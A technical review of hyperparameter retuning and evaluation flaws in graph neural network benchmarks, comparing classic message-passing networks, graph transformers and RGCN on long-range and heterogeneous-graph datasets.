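Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023), in *Where Did the Gap Go?*, searched again for good settings for GCN, GatedGCN and GINE, a version of GIN that reads edge features. They gave GPS the same treatment. The procedure was:

1. Keep every network within 500,000 weights, so that a deeper network has to be narrower. On Peptides-func the chosen GCN had six layers with 235 numbers per node, and GatedGCN had ten layers with 95.
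2. Start from a default setting with eight layers, a dropout rate of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.001, a two-layer prediction head and no positional encoding.
3. Change one of these at a time, trying three values for each. For GPS, also try a second message-passing layer and a second kind of normalization.
4. Combine the best value of each hyperparameter into one more setting.
5. Keep the setting with the best validation score, train it with four seeds and report the mean test score.

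A positional encoding adds features that describe a node's place in the graph. One kind gives the probability that a random walk returns to its starting node after a given number of steps. In the chain A–B–C, a two-step walk from B always returns to B, while one from A returns to A half the time.

The procedure tries at most 12 settings for each message-passing network and 14 for GPS, with one run each. Full grids would have had 243 and 972. Tönshoff and colleagues also changed a few things before the search, including the learning-rate schedule and GCN's residual connections, which in the original code did not bypass the last step of each layer. The table gives scores before and after:

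| Network | Peptides-func (higher is better) | Peptides-struct (lower is better) | PascalVOC-SP (higher is better) | COCO-SP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.593 → 0.686 | 0.350 → 0.246 | 0.127 → 0.208 | 0.084 → 0.134 |
| GINE | 0.550 → 0.662 | 0.355 → 0.247 | 0.127 → 0.272 | 0.134 → 0.213 |
| GatedGCN | 0.607 → 0.677 | 0.336 → 0.248 | 0.287 → 0.388 | 0.264 → 0.292 |
| GPS | 0.654 → 0.653 | 0.250 → 0.251 | 0.375 → 0.444 | 0.341 → 0.388 |

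After retuning, all three message-passing networks scored better than GPS on both peptide datasets, while GPS's scores hardly changed. GCN matched the best known result on Peptides-struct. A dozen trials were enough to show that the classic networks' original scores on these datasets were clearly too low.

### A prediction head with one layer

Most of the gain on Peptides-struct came from a single hyperparameter. For a task on a whole graph, the average of the node vectors passes through a prediction head, which produces the output. Dwivedi and colleagues had given the message-passing networks a head with one linear layer. With weights $w$ and $n$ nodes, the prediction is then

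$$\hat{y} = w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_v h_v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_v w \cdot h_v$$

This is an average of separate contributions, one per node, and each contribution depends only on the part of the graph that the node's layers can reach. Now suppose the target is the square of the average of some node feature $x$:

$$\bar{x}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_u \sum_v x_u x_v$$

The target contains a product for every pair of nodes, however far apart. A message-passing network with a linear head cannot form most of these products. If the head has two layers with a nonlinear function between them, the network can average first and square afterwards, which makes the task easy. A transformer works with a linear head because each of its layers processes information from the whole graph. Such a task therefore seems to require attention, although a better head is enough.

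Tönshoff and colleagues replaced the linear head with a two-layer one and kept every other setting from the original experiments. This closed almost all of the gap on Peptides-struct and part of it on Peptides-func, while GPS scored about the same with either head. The linear head also explains GCN's poor fit to its training data.

### Input features on different scales

Each image patch in PascalVOC-SP and COCO-SP has 14 features: four statistics for each of three colours, and the two coordinates of its centre. Their sizes differ by orders of magnitude, which makes training harder. The usual remedy is to subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both measured on the training data:

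$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Suppose one feature has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 50, and another has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05. After standardization, values of 250 and 0.25 both become 1.

Normalizing the inputs is routine in computer vision, but among the earlier papers that used these datasets, only the paper on CRaWl, a random-walk method, had done it. On PascalVOC-SP, normalization alone produced at least half of the total gain for GCN, GINE and GPS. GatedGCN gained little from it on average, but its results varied much less between seeds. GPS's published score was therefore also too low. CRaWl had scored 0.459 on PascalVOC-SP and GPS 0.375, but with normalized inputs and new settings, GPS came within 1.5 points of CRaWl.

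### A ranking metric coded differently from its definition

Dwivedi and colleagues defined the metric for PCQM-Contact as a filtered mean reciprocal rank, but the released code did not apply the filter. The model ranks every candidate partner of an atom, and an atom can have several true partners. When computing the rank of one true partner, the filtered metric removes the others from the list so that a model doesn't lose points for placing one correct answer above another.

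Tönshoff and colleagues found a further problem. The model scores a pair of atoms by multiplying their vectors, which tends to give an atom a high score with itself, although an atom can never be its own partner. Suppose an atom has three true partners. The model ranks the atom itself first and the three partners directly after it:

| Candidates in the ranking | Ranks of the three partners | Mean reciprocal rank |
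|---|---|---|
| All candidates (raw) | 2, 3, 4 | 0.36 |
| Without the other true partners (filtered) | 2, 2, 2 | 0.50 |
| Also without the atom itself (extended) | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |

The model's predictions are the same in all three rows. In the real data, GCN scored 0.342 raw, 0.363 filtered and 0.453 extended, and GPS scored 0.350, 0.372 and 0.470. A paper that used the correct filter but copied its baselines from older tables would show a gain of about two points without any improvement in the model, roughly the same gain that retuning achieved on this dataset. The ranking also changed, with GINE highest on the raw and filtered scores and GPS highest on the extended score, 0.3 points ahead of GatedGCN. Dwivedi and colleagues now refer readers of their paper to this reassessment.

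### Where attention kept its lead

On the two image datasets, GPS stayed well ahead after the same search. It scored 0.444 against 0.388 for GatedGCN on PascalVOC-SP, and 0.388 against 0.292 on COCO-SP, with standard deviations below 0.007. The gap on COCO-SP grew from 7.7 points to 9.6. This is better evidence for GPS than the original comparison, because both models had been tuned.

The hyperparameter search was narrow, though. On PascalVOC-SP, it selected ten layers for all three message-passing networks, the most it allowed, so deeper ones might have scored higher. It also changed one hyperparameter at a time, which can miss settings that work only in combination.

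### GNN+ and its 14 datasets

The team that had retuned GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT for node classification in 2024 took up the question for graph-level tasks. Luo, Shi and Wu (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks*, took GCN, GIN and GatedGCN and made six common techniques available to each. The conference version of the paper is *Can Classic GNNs Be Strong Baselines for Graph-level Tasks?* They call the framework GNN+. With every technique switched on, a GCN layer first computes

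$$z_v = \text{Dropout}\Big(\sigma\Big(\text{BN}\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\,h_u W + e_{uv} W_e\Big)\Big)\Big) + h_v$$

and then applies a feed-forward block to each node:

$$h'_v = \text{BN}\big(\sigma(z_v W_1)\,W_2 + z_v\big)$$

The vector $e_{uv}$ holds the features of an edge, such as the type of a chemical bond. BN is batch normalization, which rescales each entry of the vectors across a batch of training data. The added $h_v$ is the residual connection. The last of the six techniques, a random-walk positional encoding, is combined with the node features before the first layer.

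Luo and colleagues treated each technique as a hyperparameter. The full grid combines these techniques with three learning rates, five dropout rates and 3 to 20 layers, giving 8,640 settings per network and dataset, but they did not search all of it. Their 14 datasets include four of the five long-range ones. They left out the fifth, PCQM-Contact, because its download link no longer worked.

An enhanced classic network finished in the top three on every dataset and first on eight. The other six finishes were all third places. The table compares the best enhanced network with the best other model that Luo and colleagues list, and calls a result clear if the gap is larger than both standard deviations:

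| Dataset | Best enhanced network | Best other model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | GatedGCN+ 0.9871 ± 0.0014 | GEAET 0.9851 ± 0.0009 | clear win |
| CIFAR10 | GatedGCN+ 0.7722 ± 0.0038 | GRED 0.7685 ± 0.0019 | near-tie |
| ZINC (error) | GIN+ 0.065 ± 0.004 | TIGT 0.057 ± 0.002 | clear loss |
| PATTERN | GatedGCN+ 0.8703 ± 0.0004 | GRIT 0.8720 ± 0.0008 | clear loss |
| CLUSTER | GatedGCN+ 0.7913 ± 0.0024 | GRIT 0.8003 ± 0.0028 | clear loss |
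| Peptides-func | GCN+ 0.7261 ± 0.0067 | DRew 0.7150 ± 0.0044 | clear win |
| Peptides-struct (error) | GCN+ 0.2421 ± 0.0016 | Graph ViT 0.2449 ± 0.0016 | clear win |
| PascalVOC-SP | GatedGCN+ 0.4263 ± 0.0057 | GSSC 0.4561 ± 0.0039 | clear loss |
| COCO-SP | GatedGCN+ 0.3802 ± 0.0015 | Graph-Mamba 0.3960 ± 0.0175 | near-tie |
| MalNet-Tiny | GatedGCN+ 0.9460 ± 0.0057 | GSSC 0.9406 ± 0.0064 | near-tie |
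| ogbg-molhiv | GatedGCN+ 0.8040 ± 0.0164 | Subgraphormer 0.8038 ± 0.0192 | near-tie |
| ogbg-molpcba | GatedGCN+ 0.2981 ± 0.0024 | Specformer 0.2972 ± 0.0023 | near-tie |
| ogbg-ppa | GatedGCN+ 0.8258 ± 0.0055 | GraphGPS 0.8015 ± 0.0033 | clear win |
| ogbg-code2 | GatedGCN+ 0.1896 ± 0.0024 | SAT 0.1937 ± 0.0028 | clear loss |

By this measure there are four wins, five losses and five near-ties. This is good evidence that classic networks are competitive on graph-level tasks, but only weak evidence that they are better. Some rivals are not transformers. GSSC and Graph-Mamba are state-space models, which process a graph's nodes more like a sequence, and DRew is a form of message passing that also links nodes several steps apart.

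GatedGCN+ ranks third on PascalVOC-SP, but the table omits CRaWl's score of 0.459, which would have moved GatedGCN+ to fourth. Tönshoff and colleagues had listed that score two years earlier. One of the 14 datasets, PATTERN, may also be a poor test, since *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory* (2026) disputes what it measures.

### Scores taken from the original papers

Luo and colleagues retrained the transformers with the same search space as the classic networks, but no retrained model beat its published score, so they used the published scores. In one respect this favors the transformers, because each is represented by the better of its two scores.

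But it also means only the classic networks benefited from the new search. A search that cannot reach the score a model's inventors obtained has probably missed the settings they used, and it gives little evidence about whether better ones exist. A search space designed around classic networks may also leave out hyperparameters that only transformers have, such as the kind of attention. The main result tables omit the retrained scores, so readers cannot see how far short they fell.

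Published scores on these datasets were often too low, as GPS's 18% gain on PascalVOC-SP had shown. Luo and colleagues use the improved GPS score, but the other models' scores had no such correction. DRew's 0.331 on that dataset comes from unnormalized features. Luo and colleagues list Exphormer, a transformer with sparse attention, at 0.345, although Tönshoff and colleagues had listed it at 0.396. Neither number affects the top three, but both make the models behind the classic networks look weaker than they were. The five near-ties could easily be reversed if every model had an equal hyperparameter search.

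Comparing GatedGCN+ with GPS is more informative. *k-Maximum Inner Product Attention for Graph Transformers* (De Schouwer, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Dong, 2026) describes a GPS layer as message passing, global attention and a two-layer MLP, with residual connections around them. GatedGCN+ has nearly the same parts without the attention, so the comparison is close to a controlled test of whether attention helps.

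GatedGCN+ scored higher than GPS on 11 of the 14 datasets, and GPS led on ZINC, PascalVOC-SP and COCO-SP. Since the 2023 search, GPS's lead had fallen from 5.6 to 1.8 points on PascalVOC-SP and from 9.6 to 0.8 on COCO-SP. A message-passing network with better components could therefore achieve most of the apparent benefit of attention on those two image datasets. On the 11 datasets where GatedGCN+ led, attention may have lowered GPS's scores, because its weights count towards the parameter limit and leave fewer parameters for the rest of the network. On PascalVOC-SP, for example, the GPS that Tönshoff and colleagues tuned had vectors of length 68, compared with 95 for their GatedGCN.

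Theory also gives a reason to expect a small difference. De Schouwer and colleagues prove that GPS's positional encodings are what let it distinguish graphs that ordinary message passing confuses. A sufficiently expressive message-passing network with the same encodings could match it in this respect. The theorem doesn't settle how easily a model learns from distant nodes.

### Speed

Luo and colleagues also report that the classic networks run several times faster than transformers on many datasets. They timed one pass through the training data for GCN+ and for GPS, a graph transformer. GCN+ took 6 seconds to GPS's 46 on MalNet-Tiny, 16 to 96 on ogbg-molhiv, and 476 to 1,919 on ogbg-code2. The median speed-up across the 14 datasets was smaller, about 1.6×.

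However, GCN+ scored best only on the two peptide datasets, where it and GPS both took 6 seconds per pass. GatedGCN+ came first on the other six, but it has to compute a gate for every edge. The main tables omit its speed, which matters more for the claim that one model can be both faster and more accurate. GCN+ does have a strong result on ogbg-ppa, where it beat GPS by 0.6 points and took 178 seconds per pass instead of 276.

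### Which of the six techniques mattered

Luo and colleagues removed one technique at a time from each tuned network and concluded that all six techniques are indispensable, but their results are more mixed. Edge features raised GCN+ on ogbg-ppa from 0.299 to 0.808 but made almost no difference on ogbg-code2 (0.1785 against 0.1787). The best networks for both peptide datasets had no feed-forward block. The best GCN+ networks there also had no residual connections, which they could train without because they had only three to five layers.

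Some of the largest drops in accuracy occurred because the networks failed to train at all. Without residual connections, all three networks scored between 16% and 17% on CLUSTER, about what guessing gives with six classes. Without the feed-forward block, GIN+ fell from 98.3% to 11.4% on MNIST, where guessing among the ten classes gives about 10%. A shallower network or a lower learning rate might have recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the ablation, like the one for node classification, appears to keep the other settings fixed.

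On Peptides-func, removing dropout hurt GCN+ most, lowering its score from 0.726 to 0.675. Removing the positional encoding lowered it to 0.707, and removing normalization lowered it to 0.711. In the original experiments by Dwivedi and colleagues, by contrast, positional encodings helped little, but those networks used the linear head, which may have hidden the benefit.

### How far the trained networks look

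A GCN with a handful of layers is among the best models on the peptide datasets, although two atoms in a peptide are on average 21 steps apart. Either the network is unexpectedly good at passing information along, or the task doesn't need it. Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, propose a way to measure this. For a node $u$, the range of a network $F$ is

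$$\hat{\rho}_u(F) = \frac{\sum_v \left|\partial F_u / \partial x_v\right|\, d(u,v)}{\sum_v \left|\partial F_u / \partial x_v\right|}$$

The derivative measures how much the output at $u$ changes when the input at $v$ changes slightly, and $d(u,v)$ is the number of steps between them. The range is therefore the average distance from $u$ to the nodes that influence it, weighted by their influence. They prove that, for linear functions, this is the only formula that meets three simple requirements. One is that a node that depends only on one node $r$ steps away has a range of $r$.

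In the chain A–B–C, one GCN layer weights B's own vector by 0.33 and each neighbour's by 0.41. The weight matrix scales all three influences equally, so it cancels out and the range at B is (0.41 + 0.41) / (0.33 + 0.41 + 0.41) ≈ 0.71. The range at A, which has only one neighbour, is 0.41 / (0.50 + 0.41) ≈ 0.45.

On artificial tasks with a known range, Bamberger and colleagues found that the range of a trained GCN approached the task's range as the model's error fell. They then trained six models with the settings from Tönshoff and colleagues: GCN, GINE, GatedGCN, GPS, a transformer without message passing, and a GCN with a virtual node, which is an extra node linked to all others.

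On PascalVOC-SP, the three message-passing networks had ranges of 2 to 3 steps, against about 10 for GPS and the pure transformer. Models with a longer range tended to score higher. Adding a virtual node to GCN gave it a longer range and a much better score, so distant information seems to help on this dataset. Attention is only one way to supply it. But a model in which every patch influenced every other equally would also have a range of about 10, because two patches in these images are 10.7 steps apart on average.

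The pattern reversed on the peptide datasets. The message-passing networks had a range of about one step, which did not grow during training, although their six to ten layers allowed a much longer one. GPS and the pure transformer had longer ranges and the worst scores. Bamberger and colleagues infer that both peptide tasks are essentially local.

This inference is limited because the range was measured on trained models, none of which solves these tasks perfectly, so the true range of the tasks could be longer. The comparison also includes only six models. For the peptides, Bamberger and colleagues measured the range before the averaging step and the prediction head, where a network can combine information from the whole molecule. A low range therefore fits well with the two-layer head results, which showed that the tasks need some nonlinear function of the whole molecule's composition but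 little knowledge of how its distant parts are arranged.

A method with no neural network supports this. Adamczyk, Ludynia and Czech (2025), in *Molecular Fingerprints Are Strong Models for Peptide Function Prediction*, counted how often each pattern of atoms within two bonds of a central atom occurred in a molecule, then trained LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees, on the counts. They used default settings apart from class weights and more trees. The method scored 0.746 on Peptides-func, higher than GCN+ and every transformer in the table of 14 datasets, and its error on Peptides-struct was 0.243. Computing the features and training the model for Peptides-func took 19 seconds on an ordinary CPU.

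The results depended on counting how often each pattern occurred. When the features recorded only whether a pattern occurred, the score on Peptides-func fell to 0.706 and the error on Peptides-struct rose to 0.305. Adding the peptide's length to these yes-or-no features reduced the error only to 0.265, so the counts contain information beyond the molecule's size. None of these features covers atoms more than four bonds apart. A model that used the arrangement of distant parts of the molecule might still do better, but results from attention-based models so far have not shown that this information helps.

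### The best results so far

On Peptides-func, the fingerprint method's 0.746 is the highest score from a model trained without the validation data. The OpenCodePapers leaderboard *graph classification on peptides func* has one higher entry, 0.748, from *An end-to-end attention-based approach for learning on graphs* (2024), but that model was also trained on the validation data. Trained without that data, it scored 0.736, one point above GCN+. On Peptides-struct, GCN+ has the lowest error among these models, 0.242, and the fingerprint method is just behind.

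Newer models have kept a substantial lead over retuned classic networks on only two long-range datasets, the image datasets PascalVOC-SP and COCO-SP. *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice* (2025) puts the best reported scores within the 500,000-weight limit at 0.491 for PascalVOC-SP and 0.440 for COCO-SP, about 0.06 above GatedGCN+ on each. The same paper calls the limit overly restrictive for a dataset as large as COCO-SP. Of the two, PascalVOC-SP is the one for which the range measurements suggest that distance matters.

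Across graph-level tasks in general, Ritzert found in October 2026 that transformers, including hybrids such as GPS, led on 49.6% of datasets and message-passing networks on 43.0%. Some researchers have adopted the stronger baselines. *GraphBench* (2025), a new collection of datasets, includes GNN+ as a standard baseline. Others still treat the peptide datasets as a test of long-range ability. *Schreier-Coset Graph Rewiring* (2026), which proposes a way of adding edges to a graph, attributes its gains on those datasets to capturing long-range interactions in molecules.

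Newer benchmarks try to guarantee that their tasks need information from distant nodes. Miglior, Tolloso and colleagues (2025) introduced ECHO in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, with tasks that require information to travel 17 to 40 steps. In one, a network must compute each node's shortest distance from a marked node. *Reachability is not enough* (2026) points out that even then, a low overall error can hide a missing contribution from distant nodes, so it uses tasks in which the correct contribution of every node is known in advance.

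## Retuned RGCN on graphs with several relation types

Newer designs can use the edge types in a heterogeneous graph, which a GCN ignores. In DBLP, a graph drawn from a database of computer science publications, the nodes are authors, papers, terms and venues, and a model has to predict each author's research area. A GCN treats a paper's link to its venue the same way as its link to its author. RGCN has a separate weight matrix for each edge type. In 2019 and 2020, researchers published a series of more elaborate networks for such graphs and reported gains over GCN and GAT.

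### Twelve models rerun from their own code

In *Are we really making much progress?* (2021), Lv, Ding and colleagues set out to reproduce 12 of these models using the original papers' code, data and hyperparameters. For five of them, they repeated the original node-classification experiment and also ran GCN and GAT for comparison. Most of the original comparisons had a serious fault.

HAN, an extension of GAT, relies on meta-paths, which are fixed sequences of node types. For example, the meta-path author–paper–author joins two people who wrote a paper together. HAN combines the graphs from several meta-paths, but its paper tested GCN and GAT on only one of these graphs, so the baselines lacked much of the data. When Lv and colleagues gave GAT the whole graph and ignored the types, it beat HAN. The HetGNN and MAGNN papers had put GAT at a disadvantage in similar ways.

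RSHN's code used no validation set. It tuned hyperparameters on the test nodes and reported the best test accuracy from any epoch. GTN, which learns its own meta-paths, took 12 hours and 120 GB of memory on a DBLP graph with 18,000 nodes. GAT took ten seconds and 1 GB on the same graph, and the two models' average scores over five runs did not differ significantly.

MAGNN's link prediction code leaked label information through batch normalization. It loaded true edges and negative pairs one after the other, so each batch held only one kind, and the batch's mean and variance partly revealed which. When Lv and colleagues shuffled the test pairs of LastFM, a music dataset, MAGNN's AUC fell from 98.91 to 71.49.

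The next table gives part of the rerun, with accuracy for MUTAG and macro-F1 for the other datasets. The F1 score of a class combines the share of its nodes that a model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. Macro-F1 averages these scores over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one, while micro-F1 pools all nodes.

| New model and dataset | New model, published | New model, rerun | GAT, published | GAT, rerun |
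|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN, ACM | 91.89 | 90.94 | 90.55 | 92.08 |
| GTN, DBLP | 94.18 | 92.95 | 93.71 | 94.18 |
| GTN, IMDB | 60.92 | 57.53 | 58.14 | 58.86 |
| RSHN, MUTAG | 82.35 | 82.35 | 72.06 | 80.88 |
| MAGNN, DBLP | 93.13 | 92.81 | 91.05 | 94.40 |

GAT beat the rerun model on 13 of the 14 scores that Lv and colleagues list, losing only on MUTAG. But the rerun was also biased, because the new models kept their published settings, while Lv and colleagues describe the GAT in the RSHN comparison as well tuned. They scored that GAT by RSHN's improper method so that the two models' scores would be comparable. The results clearly show that the published GAT scores were too low, but they are weaker evidence that GAT is the better model.

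### A common benchmark and a better GAT

Lv and colleagues built the Heterogeneous Graph Benchmark (HGB) to standardise the set-up, with 11 datasets for node classification, link prediction and recommendation. Node classification uses 24% of the labelled nodes for training, 6% for validation and 70% for testing. Each model's input features are prepared in one of three ways, selected on validation data. For link prediction, the negatives are pairs of nodes two steps apart, because most models could easily reject random pairs. GCN's AUC on LastFM was 84.7 with random negatives and 59.2 with the closer ones. HeaRT made a similar change for ordinary graphs two years later.

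They also proposed Simple-HGN, which is GAT with three additions: a learned vector for each edge type, used to compute the attention weights; residual connections; and an output vector rescaled to length 1. It came first on all four node-classification datasets, but removing one part at a time showed that the edge types contributed little. On IMDB, a graph of films, directors and actors, macro-F1 fell from 63.5 to 63.0 without edge types, to 61.6 without residual connections and to 58.1 without rescaling. Without edge types, the network did very slightly better on a film-recommendation dataset, while on LastFM its AUC rose by 0.02 points and its mean reciprocal rank fell by 0.3. Lv and colleagues suggest that edge types add little because the node features already indicate which kind of node a neighbour is.

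RGCN was one of the 12 models. For node classification, it had five layers on every dataset and 16 numbers per node on all but IMDB, where it had 32, while GCN had three or four layers and 64 numbers per node. Lv and colleagues tuned hyperparameters on validation data, but they give search ranges only for learning rate, weight decay and batch size. RGCN's macro-F1 of 91.52 on DBLP may therefore understate how well it can perform. Papers on four later networks (HINormer, SeHGNN, SlotGAT and PHGT) list the same score for RGCN.

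### RGCN and knowledge-graph embeddings

In the same year, Thanapalasingam and colleagues rebuilt RGCN in current software and repeated its original experiments. For node classification, their averages over ten runs came within 0.4 points of the published scores on all four datasets. On AIFB, for example, they got 95.56% against a published 95.83%, and on MUTAG 73.38% against 73.23%. This agreement confirms that the published scores were reported honestly, but not that RGCN was well tuned, because the reproduction followed the original training procedure.

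Link prediction went less well. On WN18, a graph of relations between words, they reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.749, against 0.814 in the original paper. One of them had co-written that paper, and another of its authors helped them, but the paper's description differed from its source code and nobody still had the exact hyperparameters. By their count, at least ten hyperparameters matter, and a single training run took about 40 hours.

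The RGCN link predictor has two parts. Message passing first computes a vector for every entity, and a simple formula called DistMult then scores a possible fact from the vectors of its subject $s$, relation $r$ and object $o$:

$$f(s, r, o) = \sum_i e_{s,i}\; r_i\; e_{o,i}$$

DistMult, a knowledge-graph embedding method from 2014, is a component of RGCN but also works alone, with a trained vector for each entity. Thanapalasingam and colleagues cite *You Can Teach an Old Dog New Tricks!* (Ruffinelli, Broscheit and Gemulla, 2020) for the finding that properly trained DistMult outperforms RGCN by a considerable margin, and add that DistMult trains in well under an hour. They attribute the gap to vector length, since a good score needs long entity vectors and message passing with long vectors takes a lot of computation. Their own version of RGCN shortens the vectors before message passing and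 restores their length afterwards. It ran in 53 minutes and scored 0.717.

### A long search for RGCN

Yang, Zhao and Shen (2025), in *Are Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks Truly Effective?*, applied the retuning argument to node classification on heterogeneous graphs. They reran 20 newer models (their list names 24) across 21 datasets and tuned RGCN's hyperparameters on every dataset. In the 2025 version, they ran the newer models from official code with published settings, each on the data from its own paper. SAN, for instance, appears only on an Alibaba shopping graph, where tuning raised RGCN's macro-F1 from 22.7 to 56.3 and SAN scored 45.1.

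The results on HGB are the easiest to interpret, because several models share the same splits there. The table sets the tuned RGCN beside the 2021 scores of Lv and colleagues, all in macro-F1:

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | Simple-HGN | RGCN, 2021 | RGCN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 90.84 | 93.83 | 94.01 | 91.52 | 94.65 |
| IMDB | 57.88 | 58.94 | 63.53 | 58.85 | 63.45 |
| ACM | 92.17 | 92.26 | 93.42 | 91.55 | 94.11 |
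| Freebase | 27.84 | 40.74 | 47.72 | 46.78 | 48.20 |

Retuning raised RGCN's scores by 1.4 to 4.6 points. The tuned RGCN beat Simple-HGN on DBLP and ACM by more than either model's standard deviation, and the two scored about the same on IMDB and Freebase. On three more graphs with low homophily, the tuned RGCN came first on all six scores, by 0.3 to 0.5 points. The old RGCN scores on HGB were too low, as the narrow vectors used in those runs had suggested.

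A few newer models still beat RGCN, even at their published settings. SeHGNN and SlotGAT led on HGB's DBLP by 0.25 and 0.21 points of macro-F1, and HGSL led on its own versions of ACM and DBLP by 0.3 and 0.5. These leads are small, as are several of RGCN's.

Yang and colleagues ran the official code for PHGT, a graph transformer from 2024, and got a macro-F1 of 84.8 on ACM, well below the published 93.8. They note that the tuned RGCN, at 94.1, beats even the published figure, and take this as further evidence that architecture is not decisive. On DBLP, however, PHGT's published 94.96 is higher than RGCN's 94.65.

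### Three people in AIFB

Yang and colleagues raise RGCN's accuracy on AIFB from a reported 91.67% to 100%. AIFB is a graph describing a research institute, and the model has to assign people in it to one of four classes. Only 176 people have labels.

*End-to-End Learning on Multimodal Knowledge Graphs* (2023) lists 36 people in the test set, while *R-GCN* (2022) lists 37. The published scores show that 36 is correct. They include 91.67% and 97.22%, which equal 33 and 35 correct answers out of 36. With 37 people, the nearest possible scores are 91.89% and 97.30%. RGCN's original average of 95.83% over ten runs also fits a test set of 36, because it equals 345 correct answers out of 360.

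The gain of 8.33 points is therefore three more people classified correctly. Even if the tuned network corrected three errors and made no new ones, McNemar's test would give $p = 2 \times (1/2)^3 = 0.25$. A perfect score on these 36 people also doesn't show that a network is always right, since one that is right 92% of the time would classify all of them correctly about once in 20 attempts.

The starting score is also doubtful. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had reported 95.83% for RGCN on AIFB in 2017, and measured from that score, the gain is equivalent to one and a half more people classified correctly. Lv and colleagues list 91.67% on AIFB and 72.06% on MUTAG as the RSHN paper's scores for GAT, but Yang and colleagues list the same two numbers as that paper's scores for RGCN. One of the two tables probably has a mislabelled row.

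Choosing settings on so little data is also difficult. Schlichtkrull and colleagues held out 28 of the 140 training people (20%) for tuning, so only 29 validation scores are possible. After a long search, many settings will tie for first place. A researcher who breaks the tie by test accuracy has tuned on the test set, perhaps without meaning to.

The gain is larger on MUTAG, which has 68 test molecules. Yang and colleagues report 84.58% for the tuned RGCN, against 73.23% in the original paper, a difference of almost eight molecules. However, neither five nor ten runs on 68 molecules can average exactly 84.58%. The competing model on both datasets is RSHN, whose published scores came from tuning on test nodes. The *RSHN* page of the toolkit OpenHGNN repeats that warning and reports 85.29% on MUTAG for its own reimplementation under the same flawed procedure, so even which of the two models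 scores higher is uncertain.

The kgbench collection, which *R-GCN: The R Could Stand for Random* also uses, has better tests for this kind of graph. Its five knowledge graphs have between 2,001 and 20,001 test nodes, but none of them is among the 21 datasets. In that paper, RGCNs with random, untrained weights in the relational layers matched trained RGCNs and sometimes beat them. If training the weights adds so little on a benchmark, a small lead there is poor evidence that one way of arranging them is better than another.

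### How equal the second search was

In the 2025 version, Yang and colleagues ran a new hyperparameter search only for RGCN. They addressed this objection in the 2026 revision by also tuning the newer models over the same search space. SlotGAT, SeHGNN, MECCH and HGSL still led on some datasets after this tuning.

Yang and colleagues call their search exhaustive, and their stated grid has 4,656,960 combinations. Lv and colleagues measured about ten seconds to train a GCN or GAT on DBLP. At that speed, one pass through the grid for one model and one dataset would take 539 days on a single graphics card. RGCN alone would need 31 years for all 21 datasets, with one seed per setting. Yang and colleagues almost certainly tried only part of the grid, either by sampling or in stages. In that case, the number of settings tried for each model matters much more than the size of the grid, and a shared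 grid doesn't reveal that number.

The revision also contains a comparison on HGB under what its caption calls a unified tuning protocol. For some models, its scores conflict with those that Yang and colleagues had obtained on the same data from official code. In macro-F1:

| Model and dataset | Published | Rerun at published settings | Unified comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHGT, ACM | 93.79 | 84.78 | 92.20 |
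| PHGT, DBLP | 94.96 | 93.83 | 93.45 |
| SlotGAT, ACM | 93.99 | 93.95 | 91.65 |
| SlotGAT, DBLP | 94.95 | 94.86 | 93.35 |
| SeHGNN, ACM | 94.05 | 93.82 | 93.38 |
| SeHGNN, DBLP | 95.06 | 94.90 | 93.95 |

PHGT's score on ACM rose by more than 7 points, so its poor reproduction reflected its settings or code more than its architecture. The other five scores fell. SlotGAT's search on ACM ended 2.3 points below the result from its published settings, so it missed settings already known to work. Luo and colleagues had the same problem with transformers and used the published scores instead, whereas Yang and colleagues kept the lower ones. RGCN's first place on DBLP depends on keeping the lower scores, because its 94.65 is ahead of every other score in the unified comparison but behind the rerun scores of SeHGNN and SlotGAT.

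The conflict does not affect eight other models, because their scores are not new. The entries for HAN, GTN, HGT, MAGNN, HetGNN, RSHN, HetSANN and Simple-HGN match those Lv and colleagues reported in 2021 to the second decimal, including the standard deviations. Five new runs of each model could not have produced this match by chance. These eight models therefore kept their 2021 tuning while RGCN got a new search, whatever protocol the remaining models followed.

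### Taking the relation types away

The second half of the argument of Yang and colleagues is that the relation types themselves improve accuracy. In 2025 they tested this by deleting all node and edge types from each dataset and training a GCN on what remained. RGCN with the types beat this GCN on every dataset. The gap was 7.7 points of macro-F1 on HGB's DBLP, about 10 points on one version of IMDB, and 2.8 points, or one person, on AIFB. (The entry for Yelp repeats the numbers of a DBLP dataset and contradicts the RGCN score given for Yelp elsewhere in the paper, so it is best ignored.)

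This GCN seems to have been too weak a baseline. It scored 87.0 on HGB's DBLP, where Lv and colleagues had reported 90.8 for GCN and 93.8 for GAT. RGCN's lead from relation types shrinks from 7.7 points over this GCN to 0.8 over that GAT. Unlike this set-up, HGB gives each node type its own input layer even for GCN and GAT, which provides some type information and may explain part of the difference between the two GCN scores.

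The 2026 revision has a cleaner design because it keeps the RGCN architecture fixed and changes only the data, training on graphs with the relation types removed, partly restored or kept. According to its analysis, introducing the types raised scores by 5.8 points on average. Yang and colleagues also tested whether the gain comes merely from having more weight matrices. They randomly split each dataset's edges into as many groups as there were real relation types, repeated this 100 times, and trained the same RGCN on each version. Some random groupings did worse than no types at all, and a few came close to the real types or slightly beat them. Extra matrices alone are therefore not enough, and it matters which edges share a matrix. The few high scores are less surprising given that the best of 100 noisy scores lies about 2.5 standard deviations above their mean.

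The revision attributes the benefit of relation types mainly to homophily. When a node's neighbours are grouped by relation type, the average share with the node's own class rises from 0.42 to 0.52. Across datasets, this rise has a correlation of 0.78 with the gain in accuracy. The reported p-values treat the 21 datasets as independent, but 15 of them are versions of ACM (five), DBLP (seven) or IMDB (three). With nine independent sources instead of 21, the p-value would be about 0.01, which is still fairly good evidence.

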